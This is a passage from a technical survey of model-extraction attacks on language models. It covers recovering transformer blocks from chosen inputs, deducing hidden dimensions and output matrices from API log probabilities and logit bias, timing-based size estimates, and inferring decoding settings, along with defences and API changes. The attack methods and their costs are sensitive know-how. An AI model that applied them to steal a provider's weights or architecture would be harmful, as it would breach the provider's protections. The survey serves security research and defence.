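Language models often run in less precise number formats, such as BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In four tests with BF16 and other such formats, the median error rose to between 0.3 and 4.6 percent, and no test reproduced every stored weight. Shi and Fu also queried each layer directly. They say it is an unsolved problem to work out a layer's responses from the complete model's final outputs.

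### A complete transformer block

Zheng, Chen and Dong removed part of this limitation in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026) by querying a whole block. The block normalizes each token's vector, applies attention, and adds the result to the original vector. It then normalizes the sum, applies a feed-forward layer, and adds that result to the sum. The observer chooses the sequence of token vectors but sees only the block's output vector at the last position, so neither layer's output is visible on its own. The observer also knows the architecture and all dimensions.

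The first stage finds M, the sum of all heads' value matrices. As in the single-head method, the attention scores have no effect on a one-token sequence, so attention adds u·M to the token, where u is the normalized token.

For a gated block, the observer sends a very small vector and its negative, and takes half the difference between the outputs. This cancels the largest part of the feed-forward layer's contribution. The normalization includes a small constant that keeps very small vectors small, so the rest of that contribution shrinks with the cube of the vector's size, while the attention term shrinks only in proportion to it. The biases in a ReLU block would spoil this calculation, so the observer instead sends several copies of one vector followed by zeros. The attention term then grows in proportion to the number of copies.

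**Stage 2: the feed-forward layer.** Once M is known, the observer can compute the exact vector that enters the feed-forward layer in any one-token query. Subtracting the known part of the block's output leaves the feed-forward layer's response to that vector. Zheng and colleagues train a network on widely spaced inputs, because rounding in low-precision formats hides the small differences between outputs at nearly identical inputs that earlier attacks compare. They make the network wider than the target because training one of the correct width often fails to find all the neurons. For ReLU, they merge neurons that share a kink and keep the most important ones. For gated layers, they calculate the trained network's curvature from its weights and then apply a version of Shi and Fu's method.

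**Stage 3: the attention heads.** To find the attention output for a longer sequence, the observer sends the sequence and its negative. Negating every token vector leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two token vectors, but it flips the sign of the attention output. The model's two outputs therefore give 2d equations for the d unknown coordinates of the vector between the two layers. The observer solves them by starting from a sequence of identical tokens, where this vector is known, and moving gradually toward the desired sequence.

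The observer then separates the heads using seven-token sequences arranged symmetrically around the last token. Because each head responds differently as the last token changes, an eigenvector calculation can split the total into individual heads. The observer uses two-token sequences to recover the rest of each head's value matrix and its attention scores.

In stage 4, refinement, the observer adjusts all the recovered parameters together until the copy's outputs match those of the whole block as closely as possible. This corrects errors left over from the earlier stages.

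Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and it succeeded every time. The largest gated block had 1,049,088 parameters, with vectors of length 256 and eight heads. Extracting it took 268,088 queries in most formats, or 0.26 per parameter. The largest ReLU block took 0.47 queries per parameter. These ratios can be below 1 because each answer contains 256 numbers, so the observer of the gated block received about 65 numbers per parameter.

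The table lists the largest relative error in the output across all block sizes.

| Number format | Significant digits, roughly | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 16 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| BF16 | 2 to 3 | 8.2 × 10⁻³ |

These errors are only slightly larger than the rounding in each format, so the target's rounding probably accounts for much of them. The recovered weights can be less accurate than the outputs they produce. For the smallest ReLU block in BF16, the output error was at most 0.5 percent, but the weights of the least accurately recovered neuron were off by 8.9 percent.

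In Kim and Kim's tests, rounding the outputs to 64 bits almost always prevented recovery of four or more heads, but Zheng and colleagues recovered eight even in BF16. Zheng and colleagues' observer receives a whole vector per query, while Kim and Kim's receives one number, and their calculation doesn't have to separate several curves of nearly the same shape. Low precision limits the accuracy of the weights recovered from a block of this kind, but it doesn't by itself prevent their recovery.

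The experiments leave out important features of real language models. Zheng and colleagues drew all the weights at random, whereas Shi and Fu used trained weights but tested layers in isolation. The blocks also lack positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Even the smallest LLaMA model uses vectors sixteen times as long as those in the largest block tested.

### Several layers at once

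A language model stacks dozens of blocks, so someone observing a complete model can't choose the input to any block except the first. Xiaoen Lin, Ruijie Ma and colleagues addressed this problem in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* (November 2026). According to Zheng and colleagues, the method covers stacks of blocks with normalization, gated feed-forward layers and known positional encodings. It rescales the inputs to separate the effects of different layers, then reconstructs how the layers interact.

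The observer in this attack sees much more than Zheng and colleagues allow, because each query returns the final internal vector at every position in the text. The experiments use small models with artificial weights and compute the target's outputs in a 128-bit format, with about 34 significant digits. They therefore show only that stacking layers doesn't make recovery impossible in principle. Whether the method could work at the precision of ordinary models remains open.

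### Defences

A simple defence is to round the outputs before returning them. Suppose a service rounds to three decimal places, so each output can be off by up to 0.0005. A slope estimated from two outputs at inputs 0.01 apart can then be off by up to 0.1, but with inputs 1 apart, the error is at most 0.001. An observer can counter rounding by taking larger steps, provided the function doesn't bend too much in between. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and added noise greatly reduced recovery when the observer kept the original step size. Choosing a better step brought the average cosine similarity back to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise.

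Another approach changes the weights themselves. In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, which makes neurons more alike by penalizing differences between the weights of selected pairs during training, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers. They expected similar neurons to switch on and off together, so each kink would mix the weights of several neurons. They reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

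Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the attacks had failed for a different reason. They tested six protected networks with small steps around the kinks. With a step of 0.0001, two neurons switched together in only 15 of about 300,000 tests on one network and in none on the other five. The observer could therefore still measure neurons one at a time.

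The problem came later, when the attack grouped measurements from different kinks by neuron. The original program compared the ratios between weights and assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of them agreed. For neurons with 784 weights, ten matching ratios were enough, even if all the others differed. Training the neurons to be similar produced many accidental matches, so the program merged different neurons into one.

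Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that finds the single scaling factor that best aligns two measurements across all the weights they share, then checks whether the biases agree under the same factor. In the protected first layer, the share of neurons recovered rose from 0 to 100 percent in all six networks, with relative errors of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The networks had only 8 to 64 neurons per layer, and they tested only the recovery of first-layer weights up to sign. But the defence was meant to prevent that recovery, and they achieved it without any new kind of access.

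### The distance to an API

These observers can send any vector of real numbers, while a language model's customer can send only the vectors that belong to tokens. The attack on a complete block needs the negatives of chosen vectors, and some versions also need zero vectors or extremely small ones. The token vectors generally include none of these.

The observers also read the block's output vector directly. In a complete language model, that vector passes through all the later blocks and the output matrix before the service returns a token. The experiments also assume the observer knows the model's architecture and dimensions, which many companies keep secret.

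Discrete inputs may be a greater obstacle to extraction than token-only outputs. Under greedy decoding, the next token is a label chosen from the vocabulary, and Ito and colleagues extracted small networks from labels alone. But their method finds the boundary between two labels by moving the input in very small steps, and a customer can only replace one token with another.

Hasan and Vassilev point out that an outsider might be able to access a single layer if an operator splits a model across several machines or offers its modules separately. Such a service would be much closer to the laboratory conditions than an ordinary text API. An ordinary API exposes the last layer most, because that layer's outputs directly determine the returned probabilities, and researchers have already recovered it from production models.

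## What probabilities returned by deployed APIs have revealed

In 2024, two research teams used probabilities returned by APIs to measure the hidden dimensions of OpenAI models, and one team also recovered two output matrices up to a symmetry. Providers have since restricted access, and newer methods extract less information and cost much more.

### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

The logits are the output matrix times the internal vector, z = W·h. Since h has only a few thousand entries and z has tens of thousands or more, the logits can't vary freely.

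Take a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of 2. Let the rows of W be (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 1). A's logit is then twice the first entry of h, B's is the second entry, C's is their sum, and so on. Three prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Internal vector h | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | (2, −1) | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
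| Third | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

The third row of logits is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. An observer who had the first two rows but knew only A and B in the third could solve 2a + 4b = 4 and 2a − b = 1 to find these weights, then compute C, D and E. Any further prompt also gives a combination of the first two rows, so the table has rank 2 however many prompts the observer adds. In general, the rank can't exceed the hidden dimension, and in practice it nearly always reaches it once there are enough prompts. (The logit rank over whole sequences, which Golowich and colleagues measured, has no such simple limit.)

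Log probabilities work as well as logits once the observer subtracts each row's average from its entries, and the weights 0.8 and 0.6 stay the same.

In a real table, rounding errors obscure the rank, so the observer estimates it from the sharpest drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models with hidden dimensions from 768 to 8,192. The estimate was within 1 of the true dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because at the model's usual precision its internal vectors spanned only 757 dimensions.

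### Rebuilding logits from a few probabilities

In early 2024, several APIs returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens but let users set a logit bias. An observer could use the bias to push any token into the list.

Suppose an API returns only the two most likely tokens. For the first prompt above, D has the lowest logit and doesn't appear. If the observer adds a bias of 6 to D, its logit rises from −1 to 5, and the API returns log probabilities of about −0.22 for D and −2.22 for C. D's log probability is 2 higher than C's. Subtracting the bias of 6 gives −4, the difference between their original logits of −1 and 3.

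An API that returns five tokens reveals four new logits per query, since one place goes to the reference token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a complete list takes 25,000 queries. Later lists take far fewer because of the low rank. Once the observer has d independent lists, where d is the hidden dimension, they can compute the rest of a new list from only d of its logits, just as A and B determined the third row. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimate that each new list then takes about 800 queries for a model with d = 4,096.

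Even an API that returns only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1 reveals information about every token's probability, because lowering an unlisted token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely. If the unlisted token has probability 0.1, the top token's log probability rises by about 0.065. If it has probability one in a million, the rise is less than a millionth, so this version of the attack is much more sensitive to rounding.

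### What the 2024 studies found

Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finding the hidden dimension, d, is cheaper than recovering the whole output matrix because it requires logits for only slightly more than d tokens.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
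| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also compared their matrices for Ada and Babbage with the real ones. After the best possible alignment, the typical error per entry was 0.0005 to 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix in their tests on open models.

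The alignment is necessary because factoring the table of logits gives only W·S, where S is an unknown invertible matrix. The Ho-Kalman procedure for linear systems leaves a similar ambiguity. For the smallest LLaMA model, S would have about 17 million entries, roughly an eighth as many as W. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack can remove the ambiguity completely, because rotating every internal vector and adjusting the other layers to match leaves all outputs unchanged.

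However, production models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Very few of the possible matrices would contain only permitted values, so knowing which values are permitted could in principle be enough to recover W almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues point out that this search is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

The probabilities also revealed which kind of normalization Ada and Babbage use before the last layer. Of the two common kinds, only LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which leaves differences between internal vectors with one fewer dimension. Carlini and colleagues found this missing dimension in the outputs of both models.

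Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 complete lists of log probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Since hidden dimensions are usually powers of two, they concluded that the true value was probably 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had raised the measured rank. About 500 corrupted lists would be enough to explain the difference. This figure is an informed guess, whereas OpenAI checked the numbers that Carlini and colleagues obtained. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because known models with that hidden dimension usually do. The total could be much larger if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

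The space that a model's outputs span can also identify the model. In tests on Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output from one stage of training fit that stage's space but not the spaces of the stages just before and after it. A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes. If the logits change but stay in the same space, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space also changes, the output matrix has changed.

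### What APIs return now

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top log probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its API. The bias could still influence which token OpenAI's model chose, so an observer could search for the smallest bias that made the model choose each token. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as the attack that used five log probabilities.

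According to OpenAI's general API reference, *Create chat completion*, users can still set a bias between −100 and 100, request up to 20 log probabilities per position, and choose a temperature from 0 to 2, but support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log probability settings unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They can't with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so users of those two models get no log probabilities.

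Hidden reasoning would obstruct these methods even if an API returned log probabilities. To assemble a complete list of logits, the observer repeats the same prompt many times and relies on the internal vector staying the same. A model with hidden reasoning writes a new chain each time, so its answers would come from different internal vectors.

In July 2025, Google added log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives to its Vertex AI service, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users have since reported losing them on newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user reports that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked earlier but now returned an error saying the feature was unsupported. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*,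 could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A newer Google interface has no settings for them, according to a third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. These posts don't establish whether Google removed the feature to protect its models.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave access to log probabilities. That overlooks Google's announcement three months earlier, but it implies that Anthropic offered no log probabilities at the time. The paper also said that users could still work out the log probability of any token on the handful of OpenAI models that supported logit bias. The rank method was therefore still possible on some models more than a year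 after the restrictions.

### The ellipse on which outputs lie

The rank method uses only the fact that h has few entries. But most language models also rescale h to a fixed length just before the last layer, which further constrains the logits.

In the five-token example, all three internal vectors have length √5, so h(1)² + h(2)² = 5. A's logit is 2·h(1) and B's is h(2), so their logits satisfy

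(A/2)² + B² = 5.

This is the equation of an ellipse. With d dimensions, the outputs lie on a d-dimensional ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues also call an ellipse. Real models usually stretch and shift the vector after rescaling it, which changes the ellipsoid's shape and position, but the result is still an ellipsoid.

The logits (4, 0, 2, 2, −4) are a combination of the first two rows in the table, so they pass the rank test. But (4/2)² + 0² is 4, so no internal vector of the right length could have produced them. An outsider who has found the model's output space can easily invent logits that lie in it, but would need to know the ellipse's shape to invent logits that also lie on the ellipse.

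Two models are extremely unlikely to have the same ellipse, so a single list of log probabilities can identify its source. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' output spaces, which made the rank test useless. The true source's outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than any other model's outputs were. The ellipse test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

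One proposal is to use the ellipse as a secret key. A provider could share it with a trusted third party, who could check whether the provider's model had produced a disputed output. The check works one token at a time, so a forger could still save genuine lists of log probabilities and rearrange them to form a different text.

To find the ellipse from outputs, an observer needs d(d + 3)/2 points, one for each coefficient in its equation. That is 5 points for d = 2 and about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Each point requires d log probabilities, so if the API returns only a few per query, the number of queries grows in proportion to d³. There aren't enough one-token prompts for this many queries, so the observer has to use longer ones, whose length grows like log d. The total number of prompt tokens is therefore on the order of d³·log d.

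Finlayson and colleagues estimated this cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's prices in September 2025. The cost would be about $16 million for a model with d = 8,192 and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo.

The observer would then have to fit the ellipse by solving about d² equations in d² unknowns, where d is the hidden dimension. Standard methods take time proportional to d⁶, so doubling d makes the calculation take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and d = 64. Extrapolating from tests with d up to 256, they estimate that doing the same for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. A faster algorithm may exist, since nobody has proved that the problem requires this much time.

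The ellipse would also narrow down the output matrix by reducing the unknown matrix S to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. No attack can remove this remaining ambiguity. For d = 4,096, the reduction halves the number of undetermined values to about 8.4 million. For large models, an observer would have to do all the work of extracting the ellipse to gain this.

### The layers below the last one

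An observer who knows the output matrix up to a rotation also knows the internal vectors h up to the same rotation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses small artificial networks to study what an observer can learn from these vectors about the layer that produced them.

In one network, inputs with 8 free dimensions passed through a nonlinear layer of 32 neurons to produce vectors of length 64. The rank method gave a dimension of 40, with no sign of anything unusual. But the vectors lay on a curved surface of 8 dimensions, and Khilar estimated 7 to 8 by examining small patches of it. Similarly, a circle needs two dimensions to contain it, even though one number is enough to specify a point on it. The gap between 40 and 8 suggested that a nonlinear layer had bent the surface.

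The outputs did not determine the first layer's weights. The inputs used only 8 of the 64 possible directions, so weights that acted on the other 56 had no effect, which left 1,792 of the 2,048 weights free. The outputs also did not determine the layer's width, since adding a pair of neurons that cancel each other does not change them.

The experiments don't support Khilar's general conclusion that the attack stops at the last layer because the lower weights are not identifiable, rather than because researchers lack a better method. Many weights are free because the experiments restrict the inputs to 8 directions, and inputs to real layers may use many more. Khilar's observer also sees only the set of possible internal vectors, while an API customer knows which text produced each one. It remains unknown whether a customer can recover deeper layers of a real model, though Carlini and colleagues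 saw no obvious way to do it.

### NightVision: one log probability per token

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a customer can estimate a model's dimensions even when the API doesn't offer logit bias. Its method, NightVision, requires only the log probability of each sampled token and the API's response time. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues had considered removing logit bias an effective defence.

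Each answer now reveals one random entry of the logit table, which can leave gaps. If one prompt yields values for tokens A, B, C and E, and another for A, B and D, only A and B can form a table without gaps. NightVision therefore looks for a common set, a group of tokens that each appear at least once for many prompts.

1. The observer searches for prompts that make the model very uncertain about the next token. Strings that mix characters such as emoji, Braille, Arabic letters and mathematical symbols work well.
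2. The observer submits each prompt up to a million times at temperature 2, which makes rare tokens more common. One appearance of a token is enough, since the API returns its log probability directly.
3. A program discards prompts and tokens until the remaining table has no gaps. The table needs at least d rows and d columns.
4. The observer estimates the rank from the singular values. The drop is much less clear than in the earlier attacks, so the program looks for the point where the curve bends most sharply, then rounds to a multiple of 128.

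The second step requires most of the draws. Suppose 50,000 tokens were equally likely after every prompt, and the observer drew 500,000 tokens for each of 20,000 prompts. A given token would be missing from a given prompt's draws with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. It would appear for all 20,000 prompts with probability 0.4, leaving about 20,000 tokens in the common set. Real distributions are less even, so the rarest tokens take far more draws to appear. Discarding difficult prompts reduces the number of draws somewhat.

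NightVision then uses response times to estimate depth, the number of layers. When a model reads a long prompt, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work in each layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. The observer requests very short answers to prompts of different lengths, so that reading takes up most of the response time. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, Ellis and colleagues assume that

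time ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α.

They estimate β and α from open models whose dimensions they know. The target's times then give the product L·d, and dividing by the estimate of d gives L. Underestimating d by half therefore doubles the estimate of L.

A model built like Llama has roughly 2·V·d + 13·L·d² parameters, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, d is the hidden dimension and L is the number of layers. For Llama 3 8B, V is about 128,000, d is 4,096 and L is 32, which gives the correct total of 8 billion.

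### How accurate NightVision is

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in the estimated hidden dimension was 23 percent. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10 percent for 8 more. Mixture-of-experts models had a lower average error of 9 percent. The worst errors, from 49 to 64 percent, were for standard models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest budget did not fill enough of the table to show the true rank.

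An error of 23 percent is too large to distinguish many common designs. The original LLaMA models, for example, have hidden dimensions of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, each only 23 to 30 percent larger than the one before.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in depth and total size was about 53 percent, even when the observer knew the correct hidden dimension. Some results were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, where the errors were about 16 percent for depth and 14 percent for size. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100 percent, probably because attention accounts for too little of their response time.

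When NightVision used its own estimates of hidden dimension, its average errors for the larger models were about 40 percent for hidden dimension (d), 25 percent for depth (L) and 65 percent for size. Underestimating d raises the estimate of L, which may have offset errors in the timing formula, so the lower error in depth doesn't mean that a poor estimate of d is helpful.

The timing results also depended on favorable conditions. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, so they controlled the hardware and software. The Qwen 3.5 family needed a different β than the other families, and an outside observer might not know which family a hidden model belongs to. On a commercial service, other customers' requests, stored results from earlier prompts and hidden reasoning could change the response time. The formula for total size doesn't suit mixture-of-experts models, because it doesn't count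 the separate experts.

### Is this a practical threat?

NightVision needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, and about 800 billion in the largest case. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $200,000 to $800,000. The largest case also involves 20 billion requests, which would take more than seven months at a thousand per second. To come within 30 percent of the hidden dimension, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues that uses one log probability and a logit bias.

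These figures could fall. Ellis and colleagues assume the customer pays for the whole prompt on every request, but a service that caches prompts or returns several samples at once would charge less. They also think better prompts or a more efficient method may exist. However, a provider could easily notice someone submitting the same string of emoji and Braille a million times.

Ellis and colleagues describe one log probability per token as the minimum that modern APIs provide. But OpenAI's strongest models return no log probabilities and don't let users set the temperature, so NightVision's first stage can't run on them through the documented API. It could run on services that still offer both, but Ellis and colleagues did not measure any commercial model.

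Providers that keep returning log probabilities can still disguise a model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding extra columns to its output matrix and feeding them random noise. This defence should also mislead NightVision, which relies on the rank of the model's outputs too. Response times would still reveal something about the product of depth and width.

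NightVision is therefore not yet a practical way to measure a leading commercial model, though it shows that removing logit bias is not a complete defence. Someone who needs only a rough estimate of a model's size may do better with evidence that is easier to collect, such as how many obscure facts the model can recall.

Learning a model's dimensions is also very different from learning its weights. NightVision estimates three numbers, while even a small commercial model has billions of weights. A sufficiently complete table of log probabilities would give the output matrix's rows for the common tokens, up to the usual symmetry, but Ellis and colleagues did not try to recover them. The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers the whole matrix up to that symmetry. In the smallest LLaMA model, that matrix contains about 2 percent of the weights. Knowing the dimensions would remove one obstacle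 to the laboratory attacks on transformer blocks, but those attacks would still need freely chosen input vectors.

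## What generated text alone reveals

Customers of OpenAI's strongest models get no log probabilities, so they have to work from the generated text. Each token is one draw from the model's distribution, and one draw reveals little about the probabilities. Text is therefore a poor source of information about the weights, but it can reveal a few settings and the model's rough size, and it is often enough to train a functional copy.

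### Estimating a probability by counting

If an observer draws N tokens after the same prompt, a token with probability p appears about p·N times. For a rare token, this count typically varies by about √(p·N), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(p·N). To reach a relative error of e, the observer needs about

N = 1/(p·e²)

draws. For a token with probability 0.01 and an error of 10 percent, that is 10,000 draws. For a token with probability one in a million, it is 100 million. An API that returns the log probability of each sampled token gives the value as soon as the token appears, which takes about a million draws on average.

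A 10 percent error in a probability means an error of about 0.1 in the logit. To find a hidden dimension of 4,096 by the rank method, the observer would need estimates this accurate for more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts. The observer can use the same draws to estimate every token after a given prompt, but if the rarest token has a probability of one in a million, the total is still about 400 billion draws. Errors of 0.1 would probably also hide the smallest singular values, which are needed to estimate the dimension.

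Raising the temperature reduces the number of draws needed. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5 and the rare one has probability one in a million, a ratio of 500,000. At temperature 2, the ratio falls to its square root, about 700. If the top token's probability falls to 0.1, the rare token's rises to about 0.00014. To estimate the original logit with the same accuracy, the observer must halve the relative error in the rare token's estimated probability, but about 2.8 million draws are enough. This works only if the service lets users raise the temperature.

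### How much text would determine the weights

A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, N tokens can form only 100,000^N different texts, so each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Producing a different text for every possible setting of the weights therefore takes at least 1.6 × 10¹³/16.6, or about a trillion tokens. If the weights can take any values, this minimum applies whatever prompts are used.

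Real text carries less information. A token is informative only if the observer could not have predicted it, and some of the remaining uncertainty comes from random sampling rather than the weights. If each token carried 2 bits about the weights, recovering them would take at least 8 trillion tokens. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but then repeating a prompt gives no new information.

At a dollar per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost a million dollars, which a large company could afford. The greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a large model's weights from such text.

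Trained weights have structure that could greatly lower the bound. In an extreme case, the observer knows the whole training program and all its data, and lacks only the 64-bit random seed. If the training were exactly reproducible, four tokens could in principle carry enough information to determine every weight. But to find the seed, the observer might have to repeat the training up to 2⁶⁴ times, which is computationally infeasible.

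A less extreme estimate is based on how much information models store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would store about 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, which would take at least 120 to 220 billion tokens to transmit.

Symmetries lower the bound only slightly. In a feed-forward layer with 16,384 neurons and vectors of length 4,096, the order of the neurons accounts for about 206,000 of the more than two billion bits in the weights. The interchangeable versions of a head's key and query matrices account for a larger share, about 1.6 percent of the matrices' entries when the head's inner dimension is 128.

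Rounding has a larger effect. If the last 8 bits of each weight made no noticeable difference to the output, an observer who wanted only a functional copy could ignore them, which would halve the bound. For a model stored with 4 bits per weight, the bound is about 240 billion tokens. But small differences between weights take many samples to detect. If changing one weight moves a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.5005, the observer needs about a million draws to notice. Ildiz and colleagues' theorem on recovering a single attention layer from sampled tokens avoids this difficulty by allowing unlimited samples.

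### Recovering the decoding settings

The settings that control sampling are much easier to recover, because there are few of them. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) recovered them for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*. Companies that build products on such models may pay people to compare texts produced with different settings. In one of the paper's examples, comparing nine combinations would cost $63,000.

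To find the temperature, suppose the model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 at temperature 1, a ratio of 3. If the first token appears nine times as often as the second in the service's replies, the temperature is ln 3/ln 9 = 0.5. A cutoff that removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest doesn't change this ratio, so the calculation still works.

Two kinds of cutoff are common. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, which the observer can find by counting how many different tokens ever appear after a prompt. Nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value. If a token has probability 0.45 before the cutoff and makes up half of the replies, the kept tokens' total probability is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

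Naseh and colleagues could estimate the temperature closely with about 10,000 queries. In one GPT-2 test, their average estimate was 0.857 when the true value was 0.85. Their estimates of the nucleus total were usually within 0.005 of the true value. The estimates were less accurate when a service combined both cutoffs. For example, one estimate was 35 tokens when the true value was 40. The attack cost between $0.80 and $40 on four versions of GPT-3.

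Besides the generated text, the observer in this attack needs the probabilities that the model gave its top two tokens before the service applied its settings. These can come from the API or from a public model that resembles the hidden one. Naseh and colleagues chose the hidden settings themselves and did not test a deployed product.

Baum, Acharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering manifold structure in LLM responses through a joint Euclidean mirror*, do not need these probabilities, but they do need example responses with known settings. They prompted a language model to describe the statistician R. A. Fisher's work in two sentences, and the prompt included a percentage for how much weight to give eugenics. This percentage is unrelated to the network's weights. They used nine percentages from 10 to 90 and nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and collected 100 responses for each of the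 81 combinations.

The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so each combination of settings becomes a cloud of 100 points.
2. The observer measures the Wasserstein distance between every two clouds. This is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to form the other.
3. The observer draws a map, called a joint Euclidean mirror, on which each combination is a single point. Distances on the map match the distances between clouds as closely as possible.

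The observer estimates unknown settings by placing a new cloud on the map and reading off the nearest temperature and percentage. Changing the temperature moved the points roughly perpendicular to changing the percentage, so the observer could separate the two. Baum and colleagues tested this by hiding the settings of one combination at a time. The estimates had a clear linear relationship to the true values, but with considerable bias and scatter.

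Baum and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true settings as the numbers of combinations and responses grow. One condition is that different settings produce different distributions of responses, the usual requirement for identifiability. The guaranteed rate is very slow because the error in the distances shrinks only as n^(−1/q), where n is the number of responses per combination and q is the length of the embedding vectors. With q = 100, halving the error could take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many responses. They often saw small errors with far less data, so real responses probably have a simpler structure than the theorem allows for.

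### Estimating a model's size from what it remembers

Larger models usually remember more obscure facts. Bojie Li used this to estimate the sizes of hidden models from their answers to questions such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist studies. Li later removed 89 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. To calibrate the method, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

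The share of correct answers rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted this share better than active parameter count did.

Li estimates a hidden model's size by finding the parameter count that matches its score on the calibration line. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. Small errors in the score produce large errors in the estimate, and a score five points lower would halve it. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 percent prediction interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Even this may be too narrow, since few of the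 open models have more than a trillion parameters.

Refusals also distort the results. The method gives about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, which count as wrong answers, and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

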